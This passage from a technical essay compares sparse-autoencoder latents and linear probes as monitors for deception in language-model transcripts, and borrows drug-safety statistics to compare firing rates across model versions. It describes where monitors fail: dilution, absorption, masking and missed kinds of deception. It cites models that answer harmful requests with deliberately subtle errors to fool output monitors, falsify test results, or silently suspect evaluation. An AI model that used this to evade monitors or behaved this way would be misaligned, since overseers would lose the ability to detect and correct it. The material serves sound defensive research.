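| One latent rises by 5 | 97% | 87% | 2% |
| Five latents rise by 2 each | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| All 20 rise by 1 each | 2% | 4% | 92% |

The maximum works well when one latent carries strong evidence, and the sum works well when the evidence is weak but spread across many latents. All three monitors do badly in the middle row. A sum over only the five relevant latents would catch 92% of these cases, so the other 15 latents dilute the signal the way unrelated terms do in a MedDRA query. The percentages are only illustrative, because real latents output zero most of the time and don't follow a bell curve.

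Shi and colleagues used a version of the sum in which they added the outputs of latents linked to safe responses, subtracted the outputs of those linked to unsafe responses, and divided by the number of tokens. They used the score to rank training examples rather than to raise alarms. The score evidently found influential examples, because reversing the labels of a small number of top-scoring pairs made the reward model much worse at judging safety. But dividing by length would be risky in a monitor, because a long and otherwise honest transcript would dilute the signal from one false sentence.

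Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this but makes false alarms more common in longer transcripts. If a monitor wrongly fires on one in a million harmless tokens, independently for each token, it will flag about 1% of harmless transcripts with 10,000 tokens and 9.5% of those with 100,000. An operator should therefore set the threshold using transcripts as long as those the monitor will check. Relying on the strongest tokens may have another drawback, as *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) suggests that the sparsity penalty may shrink an SAE's largest outputs and spread the evidence over more tokens.

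A monitor's score also depends on whether it takes the maximum over tokens before or after combining the latents. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) takes each latent's maximum first. Suppose one latent fires when a model deletes a file and another fires 900 tokens later when it reports success. Taking the maximums first counts both latents, while adding the latents at each token and then taking the maximum counts only the stronger one. But taking the maximums first can also combine two unrelated events in a long transcript.

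Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead combine tokens before the SAE, by averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation and training an SAE on those averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model preferred the turn-averaged latents as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for picking out a specific turn from ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE's latents. They might work better for detecting deception that runs through a whole turn than for detecting a lie in one sentence.

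Broad latents produce too many false alarms to use alone, so a monitor could require two of them to fire in the same passage. This copies the algorithm for anaphylactic reaction, and the FDA's algorithmic queries also combine non-specific events in one patient. Suppose the broad list has ten independent latents, each of which fires on 0.1% of harmless passages, and a transcript has 20 passages. A monitor that flags a transcript when any one broad latent fires would flag 18% of harmless transcripts, while one that requires two in the same passage would flag 0.09%.

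Requiring both latents to fire in the same passage prevents many false alarms. If latents fired independently, each on 1% of harmless passages, the rule would flag 8% of harmless transcripts, compared with 57% if the two latents could fire anywhere in the transcript. Real latents aren't independent, so the rule will flag more harmless transcripts than this calculation suggests. Latents for secrecy and for money, for example, may both fire on an ordinary passage about bank passwords. Two near-duplicate latents could even satisfy the rule by firing on the same piece of evidence. The anaphylaxis algorithm avoids this problem by requiring terms from different categories, and a monitor could do the same.

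A rule that requires two categories of broad latents to fire in one passage can miss deception, because SAE training favours one merged latent over two that fire together. If absorption has merged the signs of a specific kind of deception into one latent, the second latent that the rule needs may never fire. The rule is therefore better as an addition to thresholds on narrow latents than as a replacement for them. An operator could raise an alarm when either condition is met, and allot half of the allowed false alarms to each.

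### Weighting latents by direction

None of these rules uses the decoder directions, although they show how much of the concept each latent adds to the reconstruction. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, $G$ the chosen group, and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$. The weighted sum is

$$S_G(h) = \sum_{i \in G} f_i(h)\,(d_i \cdot v).$$

Each latent counts in proportion to both its output and its alignment with $v$. In the toy example of absorption, with a parent direction $p$ and a child direction $c$, take $v = p$. When the parent occurs alone, the parent latent fires with an output of 1 and an alignment of 1, so $S_G = 1$. When the child is also present, the parent latent outputs zero and the merged latent fires:

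$$S_G(p + c) = 0 \cdot 1 + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.$$

The score is the same in both cases, so the weighted sum recovers the part that absorption hid. The sum also works for partial absorption. In the version Chanin and colleagues analyse, the parent latent outputs $1 - \delta$ and the child latent contributes $\delta$, so the total is 1 for any degree of absorption.

Weighting also keeps a strong child from overwhelming the score. If the child is five times as strong as the parent, the merged latent has an output of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10, and an alignment of $1/\sqrt{26}$. The weighted sum counts 1, whereas an unweighted sum would count all 5.10, most of which reflects the child's own content. The "short" latent in Gemma is a strong child of this kind.

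A rule based only on which latents fire discards their strength and direction. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) measured the similarity of concepts by how many active latents they share, and found that this matched human judgements less well than the cosine similarity of the activations did.

The weighted sum turns into something familiar when the group includes every latent. Since $v$ is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum:

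$$\sum_i f_i(h)\,(d_i \cdot v) = v \cdot \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i = v \cdot (\hat{h} - b_{\text{dec}}).$$

The term $v \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$ is the same for every activation and only shifts the threshold. The complete weighted sum is therefore a linear probe with direction $v$, applied to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of the activation $h$. Its output differs from that of the same probe on $h$ by the reconstruction-error term, $v \cdot (h - \hat{h})$. When Smith and colleagues trained probes on reconstructions instead of activations, performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

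If a designer has a good direction $v$, a weighted sum over all latents adds nothing to an ordinary probe and loses some information, so any advantage must come from leaving some latents out. For example, if the labelled lies were mostly about money, $v$ would partly represent money. A money latent might then raise the score of an honest invoice enough to trigger an alarm, and removing that latent would prevent it. Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a comment on the results of Smith and colleagues that choosing latents this way is a fairer test of SAEs than a sparse probe, because people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones to keep.

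The difficulty is removing the signal about money without removing the signal about lies. In the earlier example of a lie that raised a probe's score by 10, a software-testing latent contributed 5, a secrecy latent 1 and the reconstruction error 4. These figures are differences between the lie and a matched honest answer, so the software-testing latent provides half of the evidence and belongs in the group despite its label. If it had contributed equally to both answers, leaving it out would have lost no evidence.

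The same comparison shows how complete a group is. Chanin and colleagues propose an alternative measure of absorption that divides a latent's contribution by $v \cdot h$, the probe's score on the original activation. The same ratio, calculated for a whole group and for the difference between matched transcripts, gives the share of the probe's evidence that the group retains. In the example, the two latents together retain 60%, and the secrecy latent alone retains 10%. A designer could calculate this share for every kind of deception and look for missing latents wherever it is low, although a group can't retain evidence that $v$ itself fails to represent.

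The equivalence with a linear probe holds only for a weighted sum over all latents on a single activation. A single linear probe can't in general reproduce a maximum over latents or a requirement that two broad latents fire together, since both depend on the encoder's separate thresholds. It also can't in general reproduce a monitor that adds up each latent's maximum over a transcript, because those maxima may come from different tokens.

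## Whether a linear probe makes grouping unnecessary

A grouped monitor tries to reassemble a concept that an SAE has divided among its latents. A linear probe works on the activation itself, before any SAE has divided it, so a designer with labelled examples might do better to skip the SAE. In the toy example of absorption, the parent concept has the direction $p$ and the child has the direction $c$. A probe with the direction $p$ gives the same score whether or not the child is present:

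$$p \cdot p = 1, \qquad p \cdot (p + c) = 1.$$

Splitting can't affect the probe, because the activation is the same whichever SAE someone later trains on it. The probe also keeps any information that an SAE would lose in its reconstruction error. A weighted sum over all latents is only the same probe applied to an imperfect copy of the activation, so grouping seems at best to recover what the probe already had. The spelling tests by Chanin and colleagues are consistent with this, as no SAE's best latent matched the probe. But they compared the probe with one latent at a time, so a group might have come closer.

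### Tests that favour probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared latents with raw activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They ran each prompt through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. For the latent-based classifier, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average output differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations.

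Picking the best of many SAE classifiers after seeing the test results would have favoured latents by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a designer who tries every method and, for each task, keeps the one that does best on a separate validation set. They measured whether adding latents to the designer's options improved the test AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With up to 1,024 training examples, the designer chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly.

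Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents gave no average improvement in three harder conditions, where they might have helped because a probe has more room to learn accidental patterns. The conditions were training sets of as few as two examples, sets with only 5% positive examples, and sets with up to half of the labels flipped. Latents also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance by being in another language or naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

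Some of these failures came from irrelevant latents in the group. The eight latents selected for detecting the phrase "living room" included one for objects used in scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the eight by relevance and kept only the top one, the AUC on the altered prompts rose by 0.024. On a task about logical entailment, it rose by 0.052. For recognising politicians, however, they concluded that all eight latents were necessary. The best group size therefore depends on the concept, and a designer can't find it from the training data alone.

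Detecting harmful requests is closer to what a safety monitor does. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some of which used jailbreaks absent from training. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected a few interpretable latents to work better than a probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

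Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for why the linear probe did better than the latents. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may lack some of the concepts needed to detect it. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so choosing a few latents would not protect against them. The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, because they had used latents to find and remove accidental patterns from the data. They also mention work by Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour, in which linear probes again did better than latents.

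By 2026, such results had led to practical advice. Mallagundla and Patel cite a September 2026 Goodfire guide that recommends against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones.

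### Tests that favour latents

Goodfire reported a success with a known concept less than a year before its guide. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. To protect customers, Goodfire trained the detector only on invented messages, but it had to work on real ones. The detector runs a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the agent's main model and feeds the outputs of 32,768 latents to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

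On real messages, this detector had higher recall than any of the classifiers Goodfire trained on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed it. But a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the detector at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when marking half of an item's tokens was enough.

One of Goodfire's explanations for this unusual result is that its SAE split concepts less. The SAE had eight latents for every number in the activation, while SAEs in earlier studies mostly had 32, and Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts more and generalise worse from small training sets. The evidence is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference on ordinary test data. Goodfire's own SAE for Japanese had 32 latents per number and still did better than raw activations, at least on messages like those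 in training. On English messages alone, latents had no such advantage. The language of the messages may therefore matter more than splitting, since Llama 3.1 supports Japanese poorly. The advantage may also be unreliable, as *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, lists personal data among the tasks where latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

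Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for safety tasks in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma 2 models to test the detection of jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages. They added up each latent's output over all the tokens of a text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on every latent in the SAE. The regression usually had a higher F1 than a probe on raw activations.

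However, the probe had only the last token's activation, while the latents covered the whole text. Some or all of the gain could come from this difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods that use several tokens, latents looked promising at first, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results.

Gallifant and colleagues also compared the full set of latents with small selections. In one experiment on toxic messages, the full set had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for selections of the latents that best separated the classes. But in a comparison that included training in one language and testing in another, selections of 10 to 50 latents had a higher average F1 than the full set, and their F1 varied less. Toxicity may be spread over many latents within a language, while only a few of those latents may be useful in other languages.

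Latents may also make a monitor smaller. Mallagundla and Patel's topic monitor, TopicScope, uses 1,500 latents from ten layers. On Gemma 3 4B, the same types of detector using raw activations were equally accurate or up to two percentage points better, but had 2.7 to 10 times as many parameters. They were larger because they need weights for each of the 25,600 numbers in the raw activations of ten layers.

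Those figures leave out the SAE encoder weights that the monitor needs to compute its latents. For 1,500 latents, these weights add 3.84 million parameters, which reduces the raw detectors' disadvantage to between 1.3 and 3.5 times. All the detectors were also neural networks that take earlier tokens into account. A linear probe on the same ten layers would need only about 180,000 weights for seven topics, so latents don't save space compared with one.

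### Successful latent monitors used many latents

The studies differ greatly in how many latents they gave the classifier:

| Study | Latents in the classifier | Result compared with raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Worse on unfamiliar prompts |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 | Slightly worse on average |
| Mallagundla and Patel | 1,500 | Equal or slightly worse |
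| Goodfire | 32,768 | Better on real messages |
| Gallifant and colleagues | About 16,000 to 131,000 | Usually better, with unequal use of tokens |

Latents did better in the studies that used more of them, as one would expect if the evidence for a concept is spread over many latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that 128 latents worked better than 16. But the studies used different tasks and classifiers, so the pattern across them is only suggestive.

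This evidence is also poor support for a grouped monitor that resembles a drug-safety query. A team can read twenty latents and sort them into narrow and broad lists, but it can't do this for 32,768. A hand-picked group is therefore closest in size to the classifiers that did worse than a probe. None of these studies tested a group that people chose by reading the latents' passages and applying written rules, so the most relevant comparison for such a monitor is still missing.

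### A probe can miss whole kinds of deception

A probe avoids the gaps in an SAE's dictionary, but it can have its own because it learns only from labelled examples. Suppose deception adds the direction $p$ to an activation and the subject of money adds $m$, where $p$ and $m$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A designer collects lies about money and honest text on subjects that add neither direction. The simplest probe is the average activation on the lies minus the average on the honest text, which is $p + m$. If the honest text is also about money, the difference is $(p + m) - m = p$.

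| New text | Activation | Score with probe $p + m$ | Score with probe $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about money | $p + m$ | 2 | 1 |
| Lie about test results | $p + s$ | 1 | 1 |
| Honest invoice | $m$ | 1 | 0 |

With the first probe, no threshold can separate a lie about test results from an honest invoice. The second probe flags both lies but not the invoice, even though its designer never labelled a lie about test results. Well-matched examples can therefore extend a probe to new kinds of deception, but only if those kinds also add $p$. If the model represents flattery differently, this probe will miss it.

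A designer who uses a probe doesn't have to find the right latents, but still has to list the kinds of behaviour that belong to the concept and collect examples of each. If nobody thinks to include flattery, for example, both a probe and a grouped monitor can miss it.

Smith and colleagues' near-perfect probe doesn't remove this worry, because the new jailbreaks it was tested on disguised a familiar kind of case, the harmful request. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, provides some direct evidence on deception. It describes models that answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but contained subtle errors that made it harmless. These answers fooled every output-based monitor tested, while linear probes reliably detected the dishonesty. A probe can therefore catch a form of lying that is hard to see in the text,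 but the same probe might not catch a model falsifying test results.

An alternative is to train a monitor on safe text alone and flag whatever looks unusual. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, did this with latents. One of their methods sorts safe prompts into clusters by their latent outputs and keeps the set $M$ of latents that fire most often, about 1–2% of the total. It then scores a new prompt by its distance from the average outputs $\mu_i$ of the nearest cluster:

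$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \in M} |f_i - \mu_i|.$$

Across six language models, this method had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.94. Linear probes trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so doing without such examples substantially lowered the AUC. Restricting the method to a small set of latents didn't always help. On Gemma 4 26B, a standard measure of statistical distance without this restriction scored 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the method with selected latents.

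An unusual prompt is also not necessarily harmful. A monitor of this kind could flag an innocent question about an obscure subject and miss a lie told during routine work. It is better suited to choosing transcripts for people to read than to raising alarms by itself.

### Probes in deployed systems

Probes have been used more than latents in large deployed systems. Anthropic ran them while training Claude Mythos 5, and Google uses them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google's use follows research described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), in which the best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

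Their main difficulty was another form of signal dilution. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts raised costs more than tenfold. The simplest probes average their scores over all tokens, so in a long prompt the harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe first passes each token's activation through a small neural network, giving $y_t$. It then applies several learned directions $v_k$ and adds up the highest score for each:

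$$\text{score} = \sum_k \max_t \,(v_k \cdot y_t).$$

A few harmful tokens now count equally in a short prompt and a long one. A related version averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token has less influence. Neither probe is linear, and both combine several scores much as a grouped monitor does. A probe avoids dilution across latents, but its designer still has to prevent dilution across tokens.

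Google's researchers got the best results by combining a probe with a language model. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and otherwise sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

These results concern users' requests, and the study didn't test probes on Gemini's own responses. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts. Google's experience therefore supports using probes as a low-compute first check for known kinds of misuse, but it is only indirect evidence about detecting deception by the model.

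### What a reviewer can inspect after an alarm

When a probe raises an alarm, a reviewer gets a score and can see which tokens contributed most to it. A grouped monitor also shows which latents fired. If a latent for falsified test results fired, the reviewer would know to check the test logs, and if one for secrecy fired, the reviewer might look for something the model left out. This helps only if the latents are labeled correctly, and absorption makes that less certain. Goodfire describes the latents in the Rakuten detector as very interpretable but gives no results on their interpretability.

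People can also use latents to find faults in a monitor before deploying it, as when Smith and colleagues found the question marks in their harmless prompts. But they add that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without an SAE, by running a probe over ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. People label latents in much the same way. Reading a probe's top passages shows what it responds to in general, but a reviewer may still want to know why it responded to a particular transcript.

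A designer can use the probe to raise the alarm and the SAE to explain it. The probe's score divides into contributions from the latents and from the reconstruction error, so a reviewer could see which latents raised the score and how much of it the dictionary leaves unexplained. Splitting and absorption could still make the explanation confusing, but they couldn't prevent the alarm.

### Choosing between them

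If a designer can name the behaviour and collect varied examples of it, along with well-matched honest ones, the evidence favours a probe on raw activations for the alarm. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for latents even with very small training sets, so a shortage of examples alone isn't a reason to prefer them. The Rakuten result is a reason to try both when the training data is artificial and the monitor has to work on real text, especially in a language the model handles poorly.

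There is better evidence for using latents to find behaviour that nobody has thought to label, and to check what a probe has learned. Individual neurons are an alternative that requires no SAE, and Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. A grouped monitor of deception could still be worth running alongside a probe if it catches lies that the probe misses at the same overall false-alarm rate, but none of these studies measured that.

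## Comparing how often latents fire across many transcripts

An alarm concerns one transcript, but a developer may also want to compare rates over thousands of them, to see whether a new model version shows more signs of deception than the last one, or whether coding tasks bring out more of these signs than customer service does. Drug-safety statistics address this kind of question. If a group of latents fires in 32 of 10,000 transcripts from the old version and 64 of 10,000 from the new one, the developer may have good reason to investigate the new version without knowing which transcripts contain deception. Even if the increase is real, about half of the 64 would be expected at the old rate.

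### From drug reports to transcripts

| Drug safety | Comparison of models |
|---|---|
| Drug | Model version, or type of task |
| Report | Transcript |
| Event | A latent, or any latent in a group, fires at least once |
| Preferred term | One latent |
| Standardised MedDRA query | A group of latents chosen in advance |
| All other drugs | The baseline, such as the previous version |

The two-by-two table then looks like this:

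| | Group fires | Group doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 64 | 9,936 | 10,000 |
| Old version | 32 | 9,968 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 0.64% divided by 0.32%, or 2.0. It is more informative here than it is for drugs, because the developer knows how many transcripts each version produced. If the samples are random, the PRR is therefore a real ratio of firing rates. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, advise against using such ratios to compare the safety of two drugs, partly because nobody knows how many people took each one.

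### Why the unit should be the transcript

Tokens in the same transcript aren't independent evidence. Suppose the group fires in 32 transcripts from each version. It fires on one token in each transcript, except for one from the new version, where it fires on 400. The token count is then 431 for the new version and 32 for the old one, a ratio of more than 13, although the number of affected transcripts is the same.

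The count of transcripts also depends on their length, because longer transcripts set off more false alarms. If the new version writes twice as much as the old one, false alarms alone could raise the count from 32 to about 64. The developer can check this by comparing transcripts of similar length, or only the first few thousand tokens of each.

Repeated prompts cause a similar problem. If the 10,000 transcripts are 20 responses to each of 500 prompts, a single prompt that reliably sets off the group can add 20 firings. In that case it is safer to treat the prompt as the unit of analysis.

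Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos Preview, in which another model acted out test scenarios, show how much a measured rate can depend on the unit counted. Using verbal descriptions of activations rather than latents, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test in 7.6% of its turns. Unvoiced suspicion appeared in 28.7% of separate conversations and in a majority of full investigations, some of which ended with open talk about evaluation. In ordinary coding transcripts, used as the control, signs of suspicion appeared in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The rate per turn was therefore about 29 times higher in the audits than in the control. Dividing the share of audit conversations by the share of coding turns would give about 110, but that ratio is meaningless because the units differ.

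### Choosing the baseline

The same 64 transcripts can look alarming or ordinary depending on the baseline. Suppose the group fired in 0.10%, 0.10%, 0.16%, 0.60% and 0.32% of transcripts from five earlier versions, with equal samples from each:

| Baseline | Baseline rate | Ratio for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 0.32% | 2.0 |
| All five versions pooled | 0.256% | 2.5 |
| Highest of the five | 0.60% | 1.07 |

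None of these baselines is the correct one. The previous version is the natural baseline for finding what the latest training changed, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the equivalent error for cancer drugs. A signal that a drug damages the heart may disappear if analysts compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the full database and using narrower baselines as additional checks.

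*Comparative Reporting Patterns of Rabeprazole and Other Proton Pump Inhibitors in EudraVigilance* uses a stricter rule. It compares rabeprazole with four other drugs for stomach acid and treats a difference as consistent only if it is significant and in the same direction against all four. The new model version's higher rate would not count as consistent under this rule, because it is barely above that of the fourth earlier version.

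A different mix of tasks can also make the overall rates differ. Suppose that, in both versions, the group fires in 1% of coding transcripts and 0.1% of chats. If coding makes up 20% of the old sample and 60% of the new one, the overall rates are 0.28% and 0.64%. The new rate is 2.3 times the old one, even though the rate for each task is the same in both versions. Running both versions on the same prompts avoids this problem, as does comparing them separately for each type of task.

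### An increase that no single latent shows

To judge whether chance could explain a difference, the developer can divide it by its standard error. If the latents fire in shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of two samples of $n$ transcripts each, and $\bar{p}$ is the share in both samples together, then

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\cdot 2/n}}.$$

Suppose the group has eight latents, at most one fires in any transcript, and the firings are spread evenly among them. Each latent then fires in 8 new transcripts and 4 old ones.

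| What the developer counts | New | Old | Ratio | $z$ | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight latents | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| All eight latents | 64 | 32 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.001 |
| All eight plus a common, unrelated latent | 164 | 132 | 1.24 | 1.9 | 0.06 |

A developer who looks at the latents one by one will see nothing unusual, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as 8 against 4 about a quarter of the time. As a group, the latents show a clear increase, but adding one latent that fires on another 100 harmless transcripts from each version hides it again.

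A $p$-value of 0.001 is strong evidence only if the developer hasn't run many other tests. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. If the developer wrote down 20 groups before seeing the data, the limit is 0.0025, and the group of eight passes. Searching all 16,384 latents of an SAE lowers the limit to 0.000003, and nothing in the table passes. At the same rates, the group would need about 20,000 transcripts per version to reach that limit, and a single latent would need about 160,000.

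The more lenient limit of 0.0025 applies only to groups that the developer chose in advance. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to pick eight latents from 16,384, so someone who assembles a group after seeing which latents increased can always find an impressive one.

Without a correction for multiple tests, testing 16,384 latents at the 0.05 level could produce about 800 apparent differences even if nothing had changed between the versions. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of variables that imitate their statistics but have no link to the outcome. A latent counts as a discovery only if it clearly does better than its copy. By this standard, only about a quarter of the highly active latents in one layer carried information about the task. Multiple testing is also a problem in drug safety research, where a review cited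 by Cutroneo and colleagues found that most of 92 studies didn't deal with it adequately.

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, which can be too strict for screening. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. It sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\cdot 0.05,$$

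and accepts that test and every test above it in the list. Suppose three of the 20 groups have $p$-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all three, because their limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075. This seems a better fit when a discovery leads only to someone reading transcripts.

In large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that a text screen of 250,000 transcripts found apparent distress in 0.48% of them. With that many transcripts from each of two versions, a rise from 0.48% to 0.53% would give a $z$ of about 2.5. The rise might well be real but too small to matter, so a developer should report the ratio of the two rates along with the $p$-value.

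### Opening a group that passes

A significant result for a group doesn't show which latents are responsible. The totals of 64 and 32 could also arise if one latent rose from 4 transcripts to 36 while the other seven stayed at 28 altogether. That latent's $z$ would be 5.1, enough to pass the correction for 16,384 tests, and grouping would have weakened the evidence. An even rise in all eight latents suggests a general change, whereas a jump in one suggests a specific behaviour or a new writing habit that happens to set off that latent. In either case the next step is to read the transcripts.

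The developer therefore has reason to test single latents as well as groups. A simple plan is to test the 20 groups first and then test the latents inside any group that passes, with a limit of 0.05 divided by eight. Statisticians have developed more formal versions for clinical trials. According to *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, these typically flag an adverse event only if both the event and its group pass, and often represent a group by its smallest $p$-value. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, on drugs taken in pregnancy, recommends a version called the double false discovery rate, which it describes as simple to apply and better than the single false discovery rate.

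These methods would miss the evenly split example if they used the smallest $p$-value, which is 0.25 there. They help find one strong event among many weak ones. To find evidence spread thinly over several latents, the developer has to count the group's transcripts together, as a tree-based scan does for each category in its tree. For an SAE, the developer would have to build the tree before looking at the results.

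### Small counts and control latents

With thousands of latents, many will fire in only a handful of transcripts, and a ranking by ratio will put them at the top. A latent that fires in two new transcripts and no old ones has an infinite ratio. The score that Shi and colleagues used for their reward model has a built-in remedy, the constant $C$ in its denominator. They applied it to total outputs, but it works for counts too. Take $C = 12$ as an example:

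| Counts, new against old | Score without $C$ | Score with $C = 12$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 against 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 64 against 32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The constant moves the latent with two firings from first place to last. This is shrinkage, which can understate real differences in rare latents. Another option is to pool information across related latents, as Haguinet and colleagues did for adverse events, which carries the same risk of dilution.

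Shrinkage and correction for multiple tests don't remove bias, such as the effect of longer answers. Drug-safety researchers can estimate bias with negative controls, which are pairs of drugs and events that they have good reason to think are unrelated. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* used this method to test 32 drug-event pairs involving four prostate-cancer drugs. No signal remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the average and spread of the error in the controls and corrected for 32 tests.

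A developer could do the same with latents for subjects such as cooking or geography, whose firing rates shouldn't differ between versions on the same prompts. If those latents typically rose by a factor of 1.6, a ratio of 2.0 for deception would be only 1.25 relative to them. Even if the control ratios average 1, their spread adds uncertainty. Suppose they vary by a factor of about 1.35 beyond what chance would produce, a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms. The sampling error for counts of 64 and 32 is about 0.22 on that scale. The two combine to 0.37, and $z$ falls from about 3.2 to 1.9. Control latents take almost no extra computation once the SAE has processed the transcripts, so there is little reason to leave them out.

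### Masking

In transcripts, as in drug reports, one heavy contributor to the baseline can mask an increase elsewhere. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts and wants to know which types of task set off a deception group unusually often:

| Type of task | Transcripts | Group fires | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing fiction | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Coding | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Everything else | 80,000 | 240 | 0.3% |

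The firing rate is 0.9% for coding and 3.6% for all other tasks, a ratio of 0.25, so the model looks unusually honest when coding. Excluding the fiction transcripts lowers the baseline to 0.3% and raises the ratio to 3.0.

Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, give a formula for this change. If the heavy contributor has $n_B$ transcripts, of which $e_B$ set off the group, and the rest of the baseline has $n_O$ and $e_O$, removing the contributor multiplies the PRR by

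$$\text{masking ratio} = \frac{1 + e_B/e_O}{1 + n_B/n_O}.$$

For the fiction transcripts, this ratio is $13.5/1.125 = 12$, which raises 0.25 to 3.0. A developer can calculate the ratio for every type of task and repeat the analysis without the types that have the highest ratios. A ratio below 1 means that the type of task made other signals look stronger, because it added many transcripts in which the group seldom fired.

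Both effects occurred when EudraVigilance received a very large number of reports about COVID-19 vaccines. Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023), in *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, recalculated 52 signals without the vaccine reports and found that five had been masked. For the blood-disorder drug caplacizumab and heavy menstrual bleeding, removing the vaccine reports raised the lower limit of the reporting odds ratio from 0.98 to 3.47. One other signal, for the arthritis drug adalimumab, disappeared when the vaccine reports were removed. A new customer who sends a model millions of similar requests could distort a comparison of tasks in the same way.

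Masking on this scale may be unusual. In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) revealed 974 signals in EudraVigilance by removing the strongest masking product for each event. But they concluded that significant masking was rare and mostly affected events with few reports. Deception should also be rare in transcripts, so masking may still affect its detection.

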